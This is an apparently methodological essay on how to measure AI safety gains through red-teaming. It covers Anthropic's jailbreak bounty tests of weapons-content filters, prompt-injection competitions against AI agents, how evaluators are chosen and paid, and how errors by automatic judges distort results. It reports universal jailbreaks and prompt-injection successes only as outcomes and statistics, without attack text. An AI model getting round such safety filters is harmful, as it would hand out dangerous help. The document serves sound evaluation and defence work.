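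If every request had the same 31% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would succeed within 50 tries. But 17% never did, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others. When goals differ like this, the easy ones tend to be broken first, so the simple formula overstates how quickly additional attempts will break new goals. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that success rates follow a power law in the number of attempts, rather than the curve the formula gives. A company that has made 10 attempts per goal should therefore be wary of using the formula to predict the results of 10,000.

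### What no successes can rule out

The AI company Anthropic ran two large tests of filters meant to stop a chatbot from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The filters screen both what users send and what the chatbot answers. In both tests, evaluators tried to find a *universal break*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced the results of both tests, and a paper of the same name by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describes the first in detail.

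| | Invited test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A later version |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading that evaluators could rerun |
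| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight, $20,000 for the first universal break |
| Evaluators counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated time | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Universal breaks | 0 | 1 |

It would be easy to conclude that the first system was unbreakable and the second was not. But even when nobody succeeds, the true success rate may be above zero. The highest rate that would still produce no successes in 5% of tests is a reasonable upper limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

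upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 183 evaluators, this is 1.6%. At that rate, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of another 100 similar attackers succeeds.

If the true rate was 1 in 339, as in the public demonstration, a pool of 183 people would have had a 58% chance of producing no universal breaks. Counting hours instead of people gives a similar result. At one break per 3,700 hours, the chance of no breaks is 44% for 3,000 hours of attacks and 28% for 4,720 hours, Sharma and colleagues' central estimate for the first test. The results are therefore compatible with two equally robust systems, but also with a large difference, because with only one success, the true rate in the demonstration could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.01% to about 1.6%.

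The differences between the tests make it even harder to say what caused the different outcomes. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had developed filters that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and a less restrictive system may be easier to break. The shorter list of questions and the automatic grader also helped the attackers, while the one-week limit worked against them. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day demonstration would also have ended without a success. Four participants passed all eight in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

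The size of each pool depends on whom Anthropic counted. In the first test, it invited 405 people but counted only those who had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. In the demonstration, 13,960 people tried the system, but it counted only the 339 who had passed at least one question. Counting everyone would change the success rate from 1 in 339 to 1 in 13,960. The "one" in these rates was a team of two people. A company that publishes such a result should say who counts as an evaluator, and preferably decide this before the test starts.

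Even the first test, which found no universal breaks, had some partial successes. In nine of the 113 reports, evaluators got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report at first seemed to contain a universal break, but it relied on an error in how Anthropic had connected the filters.

The upper limit is also useful for planning. Ruling out a success rate above 1% requires about 300 evaluators, all of whom fail, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires about 3,000. The same numbers of evaluators give a company a 95% chance of finding a break if the true rate is 1% or 0.1%, respectively. With only ten evaluators, no successes would still be consistent with a rate of 26%.

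Anthropic also generated 10,000 attack prompts with software. The filters cut the average success rate from 86% to 4.4%, an almost twentyfold reduction, but about 440 prompts still succeeded. Each prompt had to get an answer to only one question, though, which is much easier than finding a universal break.

### The next generation of filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four systems at Anthropic, including their own version of the earlier design. They define a high-risk break as one attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. A universal break must get answers to all eight.

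| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | High-risk breaks per million attempts | Universal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Single combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Attackers found no universal break in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but this is only weak evidence that it improved on the earlier design. The final version faced 198,000 attempts, fewer than any of the others. If it were no better than the earlier design, that many attempts would produce 1.1 universal breaks on average, and there would be a 32% chance of none.

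For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare the number of high-risk breaks per thousand attempts, which depends much less on how much testing each system received. By that measure, the final version looks almost four times as robust as the earlier design, but its rate is based on a single break. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one break or none about 12% of the time, and at the two-stage filter's rate, almost half the time. These calculations assume that breaks occur independently. If one person's discovery leads to several breaks, the evidence is even weaker.

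The time to the first discovery has the same problem as the any-success measure. The only high-risk break of the final version took 30 hours to develop, longer than the fastest one for any other system. But the fastest of 13 breaks will usually take less time than a single break, even if both systems are equally hard to break. If the times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average.

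The two-stage filter withstood 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme without a universal break, but experts outside the programme found universal breaks using automated tools and substantial effort. When a test produces no successes, the upper limit it gives on the success rate therefore applies only to people like those who took part, using similar methods.

### How successes grow in public competitions and bug bounties

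Very large pools of evaluators can make the any-success measure useless for comparing models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants succeeded against every model on every type of violation they targeted.

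The researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. With one attack per target, the models failed on between 20% and 60% of the targets, so some looked much more robust than others. Most models failed on nearly all targets when the researchers used ten attacks per target.

In a later competition, the any-success measure still separated the models but made the gap look much smaller. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. They broke Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13 of them, less than a threefold difference.

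The Opus result also shows that the simple formula can be far off. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, or roughly 324 per scenario. If they had spread these evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken Opus in about 80% of the scenarios. They broke it in 35%, so the successful attempts were concentrated in relatively few scenarios.

For every model, total successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants may not have kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, because someone who has found an attack that works can reuse it with small changes. The result also doesn't show how much a larger pool of participants would have found, since the researchers plotted successes against attempts instead of people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the other 414 for only about 12%.

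One person can greatly change such a result. A single participant supplied all 63 attacks in the most widely effective group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Another pool of 464 people might have included nobody who found this approach, or several who did.

Software companies have longer experience with large pools, through bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 programmes and reported that a programme with twice as many researchers found more than twice as many bugs on average.

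Running a programme for longer seems to help less. The number of bugs found per week fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme started. If that trend holds, doubling the length of a programme raises the total number of bugs found by only about half. Maillart and colleagues explain that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in one programme, while a new researcher brings different skills and ways of thinking.

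That would be a reason to hire new evaluators instead of paying the same ones for longer. However, the study compared existing programmes and didn't assign researchers to them at random. Programmes with many bugs or generous rewards may attract more researchers, which would make each additional researcher look more productive than they are.

Counting distinct weaknesses, as bug bounties do, can also show a gain when evaluators have broken both versions of a model. Suppose the old version has four weaknesses, the new one has one of them, and each evaluator has an independent 1% chance of finding each weakness. An evaluator then has about a 4% chance of breaking the old version and a 1% chance of breaking the new one, as in the first example. With 300 evaluators per version, the company can expect to find 3.8 weaknesses in the old version and 0.95 in the new one. With ten, it can expect to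 find 0.38 and 0.10. The ratio in this example is 4 for any number of evaluators. In practice, weaknesses vary in how hard they are to find, and somebody has to decide when two successes exploit the same weakness.

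## Choosing, paying and instructing the evaluators

A model's measured gain in robustness depends on who attacks it, so two pools of evaluators of the same size can measure very different gains from the same change. For example, retraining that mainly blocks well-known tricks will stop many beginners but few experts.

Suppose novices succeed on 10% of their attempts against the old version of a model and experts on 40%. Retraining prevents 80% of the novices' successes and 10% of the experts', so the rates fall to 2% and 36%. Everyone makes the same number of attempts.

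| Pool | Old version | New version | Successes prevented | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 10% | 2% | 80% | 5.0 |
| One expert in ten | 13% | 5.4% | 58% | 2.4 |
| Half experts | 25% | 19% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Experts only | 40% | 36% | 10% | 1.1 |

If a company starts with ten experts and then adds 90 novices through open recruitment, it moves from the last row to the second. The measured reduction rises from 10% to 58%, although the model and the experts have not changed. Adding evaluators leaves the expected average unchanged only if the newcomers come from the same population.

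The overall reduction depends on how many of the successes against the old version came from novices and how many from experts. With one expert in ten evaluators, novices supply nine of every 13 successes, so the reduction is 9/13 × 80% + 4/13 × 10%, or 58%. If each expert made five times as many attempts as each novice, experts would supply 20 of every 29 successes, and the reduction would be 32%.

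The company can avoid most of this problem by reporting the two groups' results separately. Readers can then work out the gain for whatever mix of attackers they expect.

### How uneven a pool can be

Evaluators recruited from a single group still differ from one another. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say harmful things. The researchers assigned people at random to models of three sizes and four types, without telling them which model they were testing. Those models are long obsolete, but few studies describe their evaluators as fully.

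About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. That is around 620 attempts each, against 28 for everyone else, so an average over all attempts mostly describes those 50. If person i makes a share wᵢ of the attempts, the pool gives about as much information about differences between people as

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

equally active people. For these 324 crowdworkers, the result is at most about 77. Prize competitions can be just as lopsided, as in the 2026 contest with 464 participants.

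Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each person's ability and found that some were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. Their main conclusions about the models held after they adjusted for these differences. But the adjustment assumed a single level of ability for each person, so it couldn't show whether a safety measure worked better against weak attackers than against strong ones. In the example above, a company could know everyone's ability perfectly and still get a different gain from each mix of attackers.

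### What each kind of evaluator finds and costs

The next table compares five common sources of evaluators. The costs come from single exercises, and the last two columns are rough generalisations.

| Evaluators | Cost | What they tend to find | How the group selects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $1.50–$1.90 per conversation in 2022 | Quick failures and variations on a trick that works | People who find the task worth the pay stay and do most of the work |
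| Trained contractors | Hourly pay plus training | Failures that take practice and fit the instructions | The company keeps those it considers good at the task |
| Outside experts | About $140 an hour in 2026 | New or elaborate failures | A small group who can choose their projects |
| Prize competitors | About 10 cents per attempt in 2025 | Whatever the scoring rewards | Confident people with free time |
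| The developer's staff | Salaries | Failures that require close knowledge of the model | People who often know which version should do better |

The crowdworker figure comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. The expert figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who paid about $20,000 for 144 hours. The competitor figure is the $171,800 prize pool in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divided by 1.8 million attempts. The cost per attempt is low partly because most competitors win nothing and many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones.

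A large, low-cost pool of evaluators can miss attacks that a few knowledgeable people find quickly. The models in the 2022 exercise had been trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempt to exploit that. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' data. In the injury-classifier experiments, Redwood's contractors and a member of its research team differed in a similar way.

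Staff are less suitable for measuring the gain in robustness. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe common criticisms that in-house testers often know too much about what they are testing and that they work from the developer's own list of harms. A company could ask its staff to look for new kinds of failure and leave comparing the versions to outsiders who don't know which one they are testing.

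An "expert" can also be someone who knows the subject or someone who is skilled at breaking models. A chemist can tell whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry is dangerous but may be poor at getting it to give a dangerous one. A specialist in breaking models may get an answer but be unable to judge it. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers asked for weapons instructions, and neither they nor the researchers could easily evaluate the answers. Tests of dangerous knowledge usually need both kinds of expert.

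### Expert times and competition results

AISI measured a 40-fold gain between two models, from 10 minutes of expert time to more than seven hours. The expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public to break the first model, but needed a new general way around the safeguards of the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop something similar. If a novice could find and apply the public weakness almost as fast as the expert did, the gain against novices would be much more than 40-fold.

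The gain also depends on what the experts ask the model for. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In another comparison, AISI's experts got around one model's safeguards much faster with other kinds of request.

Competitors vary widely in speed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in which 217 of the 504 registrants took an active part. Of those 217, 39 solved their first challenge within an hour, while 68 needed more than a day. The paper attributes the spread to a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. That is plausible, but the elapsed time also includes hours people spent sleeping or at their jobs.

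An organiser can use an open contest to recruit a stronger team for a second test. In 2024, Kennedy and colleagues opened an online exercise, run with NIST, to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then chose the team for an in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers.

High scorers are partly lucky, though, so their scores will usually fall in a second test even if the model is no harder to break. In the earlier example, with 20 attempts per person and an average success rate of 20%, luck accounted for about a third of the variance in people's scores. Someone who scored 50% would, on average, score about 40% next time. A company that tests the old version in the qualifying round and the new one in the final would mistake that drop for a robustness gain.

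### Learning during the evaluation

Evaluators may also improve during the evaluation. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions against one fixed model for the 2022 question-writing contest, and they describe the work in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. Over four sessions in which one person worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 to 0.44, 0.50 and finally 0.61.

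This is weak evidence of learning. The four sessions contained only 43 questions with a clear result, and the totals imply that the first session had at most about five of them. In sessions with two people, the shares stayed between 0.57 and 0.62 with no trend, although the pairs changed between sessions.

Working together also cost more per success. One person needed about 26 minutes, a pair needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and a group of three needed 74. The elapsed time was about 25 minutes in all three cases, so a company would have paid two or three people for roughly the output of one. But the contest's winning team also worked in groups, so this result may reflect these three people more than teamwork in general.

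Even modest learning can distort a comparison if everyone attacks the old version first and the new one later. In the earlier crossed design, where half the evaluators started with each version, part of the carry-over cancelled out. Here none of it does:

measured gain = true gain − d

where d is again the number of points by which practice on the old version raises later scores on the new one. With a true gain of 9 points and d of 2, the company measures 7. If everyone attacks the new version first, practice on it raises later scores on the old one by c points, and the measured gain is 9 + c. With c at 6, as before, that is 15 points.

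Public contests have the same problem when organisers add models late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may have been inflated because the model joined the month-long competition partway through, after participants had practised on the others. AISI's two tests were of models released six months apart. If its experts became more skilful between the tests, the 40-fold gain is an underestimate.

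Hiring new evaluators for the second test removes the effect of practice from the first, but they may have read about attacks in the meantime. It is safer to keep the old version running and test both versions at the same time, assigning evaluators to them at random. A practice period before the measured attempts also helps, if it lasts until evaluators' success rates stop rising.

### How pay and rules change the result

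The pay scheme affects which failures people look for. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, most crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template with different words. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low quality, but they were a sensible response to the pay scheme.

| Rule | Failures it favours | Who is likely to leave or lose out |
|---|---|---|
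| Pay per attempt | Fast, repetitive ones | People who want to think before each attempt |
| Pay per success | Easy ones, and variations on a success | People who rarely succeed, especially against the harder version |
| A prize for the first break only | Hard ones, but often just one | People who doubt they can win, and everyone once somebody has |
| A cap on attempts | A wider mix, because no one person dominates | Productive people, who must stop just after learning the task |
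| A minimum severity | Fewer but more serious ones | People who can find only borderline failures |
| A short time limit | Those that known tricks can find | Slow starters, who count as having failed |

A prize for the first break suits a test of whether anybody can break a model, because it gives the best attackers a reason to spend weeks trying. It is a poor way to measure an average across evaluators, because most ordinary evaluators have little reason to stay. Someone with a one in 500 chance of winning $10,000 has expected winnings of $20, however many hours the attempt takes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used separate prizes for the total number of breaks, speed and first breaks.

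Time limits can matter just as much. If the organisers of the contest with 217 active participants had stopped it after a day, at least 68 of them (31%) would have finished without a success.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to different ways of writing questions. One group just wrote questions. Another was told to beat a model, could see its answers, and earned a bonus for each confirmed error. The confirmed error rate was 0.63% in the first group and 1.86% in the second. The second set-up roughly tripled the rate, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the bonus, the instructions and the feedback.

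### What the instructions do

The best available test of instructions, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used a language model instead of people as the attacker. The model carried out 22,500 attacks, following 45 rewritten versions of the instructions from five real exercises with human evaluators. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower with definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%).

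The researchers had only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets could explain both results. The evidence on the type of harm is stronger because they varied it deliberately. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). People may respond differently from software, but a company should at least expect the wording of its instructions to matter.

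Giving both groups of evaluators the same instructions makes the comparison fair, but the measured gain still applies only to people with those instructions. Suppose the instructions include three example tricks, and retraining blocked only those three. Evaluators who rely on the examples will find the new version much harder to break, while people who never saw them may notice little difference.

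### When more people give up on the harder version

Random assignment gives both versions similar evaluators at the start, but the groups can become different if people leave. Suppose each version gets ten strong evaluators and ten weak ones. Strong evaluators succeed on 30% of their attempts against the old version and 15% against the new one, while weak evaluators succeed on 10% and 5%. The true average success rates are 20% and 10%, a twofold gain in robustness.

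Everyone finishes the test of the old version, but eight people give up on the new one and the company discards their attempts.

| Who gives up on the new version | New version's measured rate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 2.0-fold |
| Eight weak evaluators | 13.3% | 1.5-fold |
| Eight strong evaluators | 6.7% | 3.0-fold |

Weak evaluators may leave because they never succeed, which makes the gain look smaller, while strong ones may leave because they can earn more elsewhere, which makes it look larger. Paying per success encourages both, because evaluators earn less for attacking the harder version. The 2021 trial had a mild form of this problem, although its base pay limited the difference in earnings. Each model had 30 to 40 evaluators, a spread no larger than chance would explain, so there is no sign that many more people gave up on some models than on others.

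Paying evaluators for their time, with the same bonus for finishing on either version, should reduce the problem of people leaving early. The company should also count the attempts people made before leaving, and report how many left each version and when. If many left, it can recalculate the robustness gain under different assumptions about how those people would have done.

Removing people afterwards can cause the same bias. In *Models in the Loop*, 1,931 people took part but only 1,559 contributed to the final data. One exclusion rule removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. In a comparison of two models, people facing the one that is harder to fool might try stranger questions and fall below such a threshold more often. It is better to drop the invalid attempts and keep the person, or to exclude people based on a practice round before assigning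 them to a model.

### Does a more varied pool find different failures?

Many researchers argue that a more varied group of evaluators improves testing, but few have measured the effect. Kennedy and colleagues recommend drawing evaluators from a whole country or region, because people who know the local norms can recognise harms that a developer would miss. That is a good reason to include them when testing for local harms. One of the exercises they describe, organised with a Singapore government agency, covered nine countries and languages, but it didn't include a less varied group for comparison, so it can't show how much the variety added.

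The 2022 exercise can't settle the question either. About two thirds of the 115 crowdworkers who answered a survey had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans. But Anthropic had collected the data anonymously, so the researchers couldn't link anyone's background to their attacks.

There is slightly more evidence on whether knowing the subject helps evaluators. Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled the model with 11 of their 17 questions on music, science and technology, which they knew fairly well, but only 14 of 40 on comics, sport and video games, which were unfamiliar to them. However, they grouped the subjects this way after seeing the results, and some of the passages on unfamiliar subjects were also full of facts and lists, which they found harder to work with.

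A simple but expensive way to test whether the mix of evaluators matters would be to have groups with different backgrounds attack the same two versions of a model for the same number of hours, then compare the types of failure they find and the gain they measure. If the groups find different failures but measure the same gain, the mix matters for discovering problems but not for comparing the versions. Each group would have to be large enough to measure the gain on its own, and two or three people per language would be too few.

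### What to record about the pool

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* lists 13 ways in which instructions vary, including the expertise they require, the incentives they offer and the time they allow. It asks researchers to publish their instructions, or at least to describe them in those 13 respects. It calls results without their instructions "uninterpretable", which is too strong for a comparison where both groups had the same ones, but nobody could repeat the evaluation without them. To recruit a similar pool, another team would need:

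- where the company advertised, who was eligible, and how many people applied, started, finished and counted in the result;
- what the evaluators knew about the subject and about attacking models, and whether any had attacked an earlier version;
- the full instructions, including examples, definitions, forbidden methods and the rule for judging success;
- the pay scheme, and what people actually earned per hour against each version;
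- the dates, the order of the versions, the limits on time and attempts, and what feedback and tools people had;
- whether they worked alone, in teams or with access to each other's ideas;
- each person's hours, attempts, successes and skipped tasks, without names.

Romero Diaz and colleagues skipped texts that looked too hard and did not record how many, so their success rate covers only the texts they chose to use.

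Two pools may still differ in ways that no description captures. To check for this, the company could have every evaluator spend the first half hour attacking the same freely available model, and publish the results. Another team could then give its own recruits the same test. If they succeed twice as often, the team has recruited a stronger pool and shouldn't expect to measure the same gain.

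## Checking that a reported break is a real failure

Evaluators usually earn more when they report a break, so their claims alone can't be counted as the result. Even honest evaluators sometimes misread a passage or write a question with two defensible answers. They also submit more borderline cases as a model gets harder to break, which Ziegler and colleagues found with their injury classifiers.

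### Claimed and confirmed breaks

When Sheng and colleagues had people attack a model that answers questions about images, the evaluators asked 75,669 questions and claimed the model got 33,074 wrong. Other workers confirmed 28,522 of these claims, so about one in seven failed the check. About half failed in the experiment by Nie and colleagues, where the model judged whether one statement follows from another and a claim meant that its label differed from the one the writer intended.

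| Evaluation | Claimed error rate | Confirmed error rate | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 43.7% | 37.7% | 86% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |
| Adversarial NLI, all rounds | 18.5% | 9.5% | 51% |

Sheng and colleagues compare their confirmed error rate of 37.7% with the 9.5% for Adversarial NLI and suggest that models are much easier to fool about images. Their rate of confirmed errors is about four times as high, but their rate of claimed errors is only 2.4 times as high. Both comparisons are loose because the models and the rules differed as well as the tasks.

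In the Adversarial NLI rounds, counting claimed errors without checking them would have understated the robustness gain. Between the first two rounds, the confirmed error rate fell by 56%, but the rate of all claimed errors fell by only 44%, because unconfirmed claims, which were the writers' mistakes, fell only from 11.4% of all examples to 8.5%.

Some false claims also pass the check. Sheng and colleagues later collected ten answers to each confirmed question and let people choose "unanswerable". This was the most common answer to questions that weren't yes-or-no or about numbers, and a program that always gave it would have scored about 9% on them.

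### A checking procedure

The company should write down what counts as a failure before the evaluation starts, and use the same text for both versions. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 conversations by how well the evaluator had made the chatbot "say something bad", without defining "bad". They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Among the reviewers and the original evaluator, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 for a yes or no rating. Leaving out the evaluator raised the yes or no figure to 0.55, which is still low.

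Evaluators must decide whether an answer counts as a break whenever it complies with a harmful request, or only if it could also cause harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used different criteria for different requests. For weapons or hacking, they counted any answer that gave the steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, they counted only answers that could plausibly cause harm. For AI agents, the criterion can be an observable action. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did not count an agent as broken if it only read malicious instructions.

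Judges should not know which version they are judging, since people who expect the new version to be safer may judge it more leniently. The company can remove the labels and shuffle the two versions' transcripts together, although a version's style may still reveal which it is. The same judges should also score both versions. In *STAR* (2024), a study of attacks aimed at demographic groups, judges who belonged to the targeted group saw a broken rule in 45% of conversations, and other judges in 38%. If one kind of judge scored version A and the other scored version B, that gap would look like a difference between the versions.

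Two judges should label each claimed break separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If each judge wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, this procedure wrongly accepts 2.8%. But mistakes are rarely independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with those of several automatic judges, which are AI models that decide whether an attack succeeded. On some kinds of request, the automatic judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

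Judges can grade severity at the same time. The scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* runs from 1 for explicit refusal, through 3 for partial compliance, to 5 for full compliance, and scores of 3 or higher count as harmful. It measures how fully the model complied, so full compliance with a fairly harmless request still scores 5. A company that cares about consequences needs a scale that describes what could happen as a result of the response.

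Whatever severity scale it uses, the company should publish the number of breaks at each grade. Suppose version A has 80 breaks, with 30 at grade 3, 30 at grade 4 and 20 at grade 5, and version B has 40, with 28, 10 and 2 at the same grades. The gain is twofold across all breaks, about fourfold at grade 4 and above, and tenfold at grade 5. Redwood found tentative evidence of a similar shift towards milder breaks in a small set of blind severity ratings.

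Finally, judges should check a sample of the attempts that nobody claimed as breaks, mixed in with the claimed ones. *Defense-as-Skill* describes two such audits of automatic judges, each with equal numbers of reported attack successes and failures. About 12% of the reported successes were false in one audit and 4% in the other, and none of the reported failures was actually a success. But even if a sample contains no missed breaks, there may be many among the attempts that weren't checked. If version A has 320 unclaimed attempts and judges find no breaks in 60 of them, up to 5% of the 320 could still be breaks. That would be 16 missed breaks, compared with 80 claimed ones.

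### How judge errors change the measured gain

A judge's *true-positive rate* is the share of real failures that the judge counts as failures. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other attempts that the judge wrongly counts. Then

measured rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose version A truly fails on 2% of attempts and version B on 1%, and evaluators make 2,000 attempts on each. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other attempts.

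| | Real failures | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 | 36 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Version B | 20 | 18 | 99 | 5.9% |

The twofold gain now looks only 1.15-fold. The difference between the versions shrinks less, from 1 percentage point to 0.85, because the false positives are nearly the same for both versions and mostly cancel out. When failures are rare, false positives can outnumber them even if the false-positive rate is low. If the judge wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the attempts that weren't real failures, the gain would look only 1.6-fold.

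False positives also accumulate when an attack gets many tries and any one success counts, because each try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested one attack that tried each request up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false positives.

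A judge can have high accuracy and still miss every break. The judge in the example is correct on 95% of all attempts, but a judge that never reported a break would be correct on 98% of version A's attempts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept almost every answer from a model that is usually correct.

Using a judge that is equally accurate on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of all attempts and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its other answers, while for the second system it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%.

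### Eight judges score the same answers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or let an automatic judge decide what was harmful.

The researchers then gave eight automatic judges from these papers the same answers. One set contained 520 answers each from Llama 2 and Llama 3, two small older models from Meta, given under the same automated attack. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 by hand and found that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automatic judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

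The success rate also depended on the cutoff score. With one judge, which scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes but 1.3% if only a 5 counted. With another, which scored from 0 to 10, the cutoff made little difference because most scores were at one end or the other.

Six of the eight judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other. The other two disagreed about which was more robust. The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer is a clear example of what the attacker requested, and OpenAI Moderation checks the text of the answer alone. The counts that Wan and colleagues report imply the following:

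| Judge | Model | Failures caught | Other answers wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look more robust, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less robust because it flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons, but the OpenAI Moderation difference probably isn't.

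These "failures" are one person's labels, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that another annotator might disagree. But a reversal between two automatic judges doesn't depend on the human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an even larger reversal, in which a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

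All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 labelled failures, so a company with little time for human checking should start with the answers its judges disagree on.

### Correcting the measured rate

If people label a sample of the attempts, the company can compare their labels with the judge's decisions and estimate both of the judge's rates. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

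true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The corrected failure rate is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%, for version A and (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%, for version B. The correction works only if the judge flags real failures more often than other attempts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to set a pass mark. A company that wants a true failure rate below 1% should require a measured rate below 5.85% from this judge.

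The correction is only as good as the estimates of the judge's rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula for the variance that includes this uncertainty. If p is the measured rate from n attempts, θ the corrected rate, T the true-positive rate estimated from m₁ real failures, and F the false-positive rate estimated from m₀ other attempts, then

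variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² × T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

More automatic judgments reduce only the first term. Suppose people label 200 random attempts on version A and find four real failures. Even with unlimited automatic judgments, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2% that the company wants to measure. Using only the 200 human labels would give a standard error of 1.0 point.

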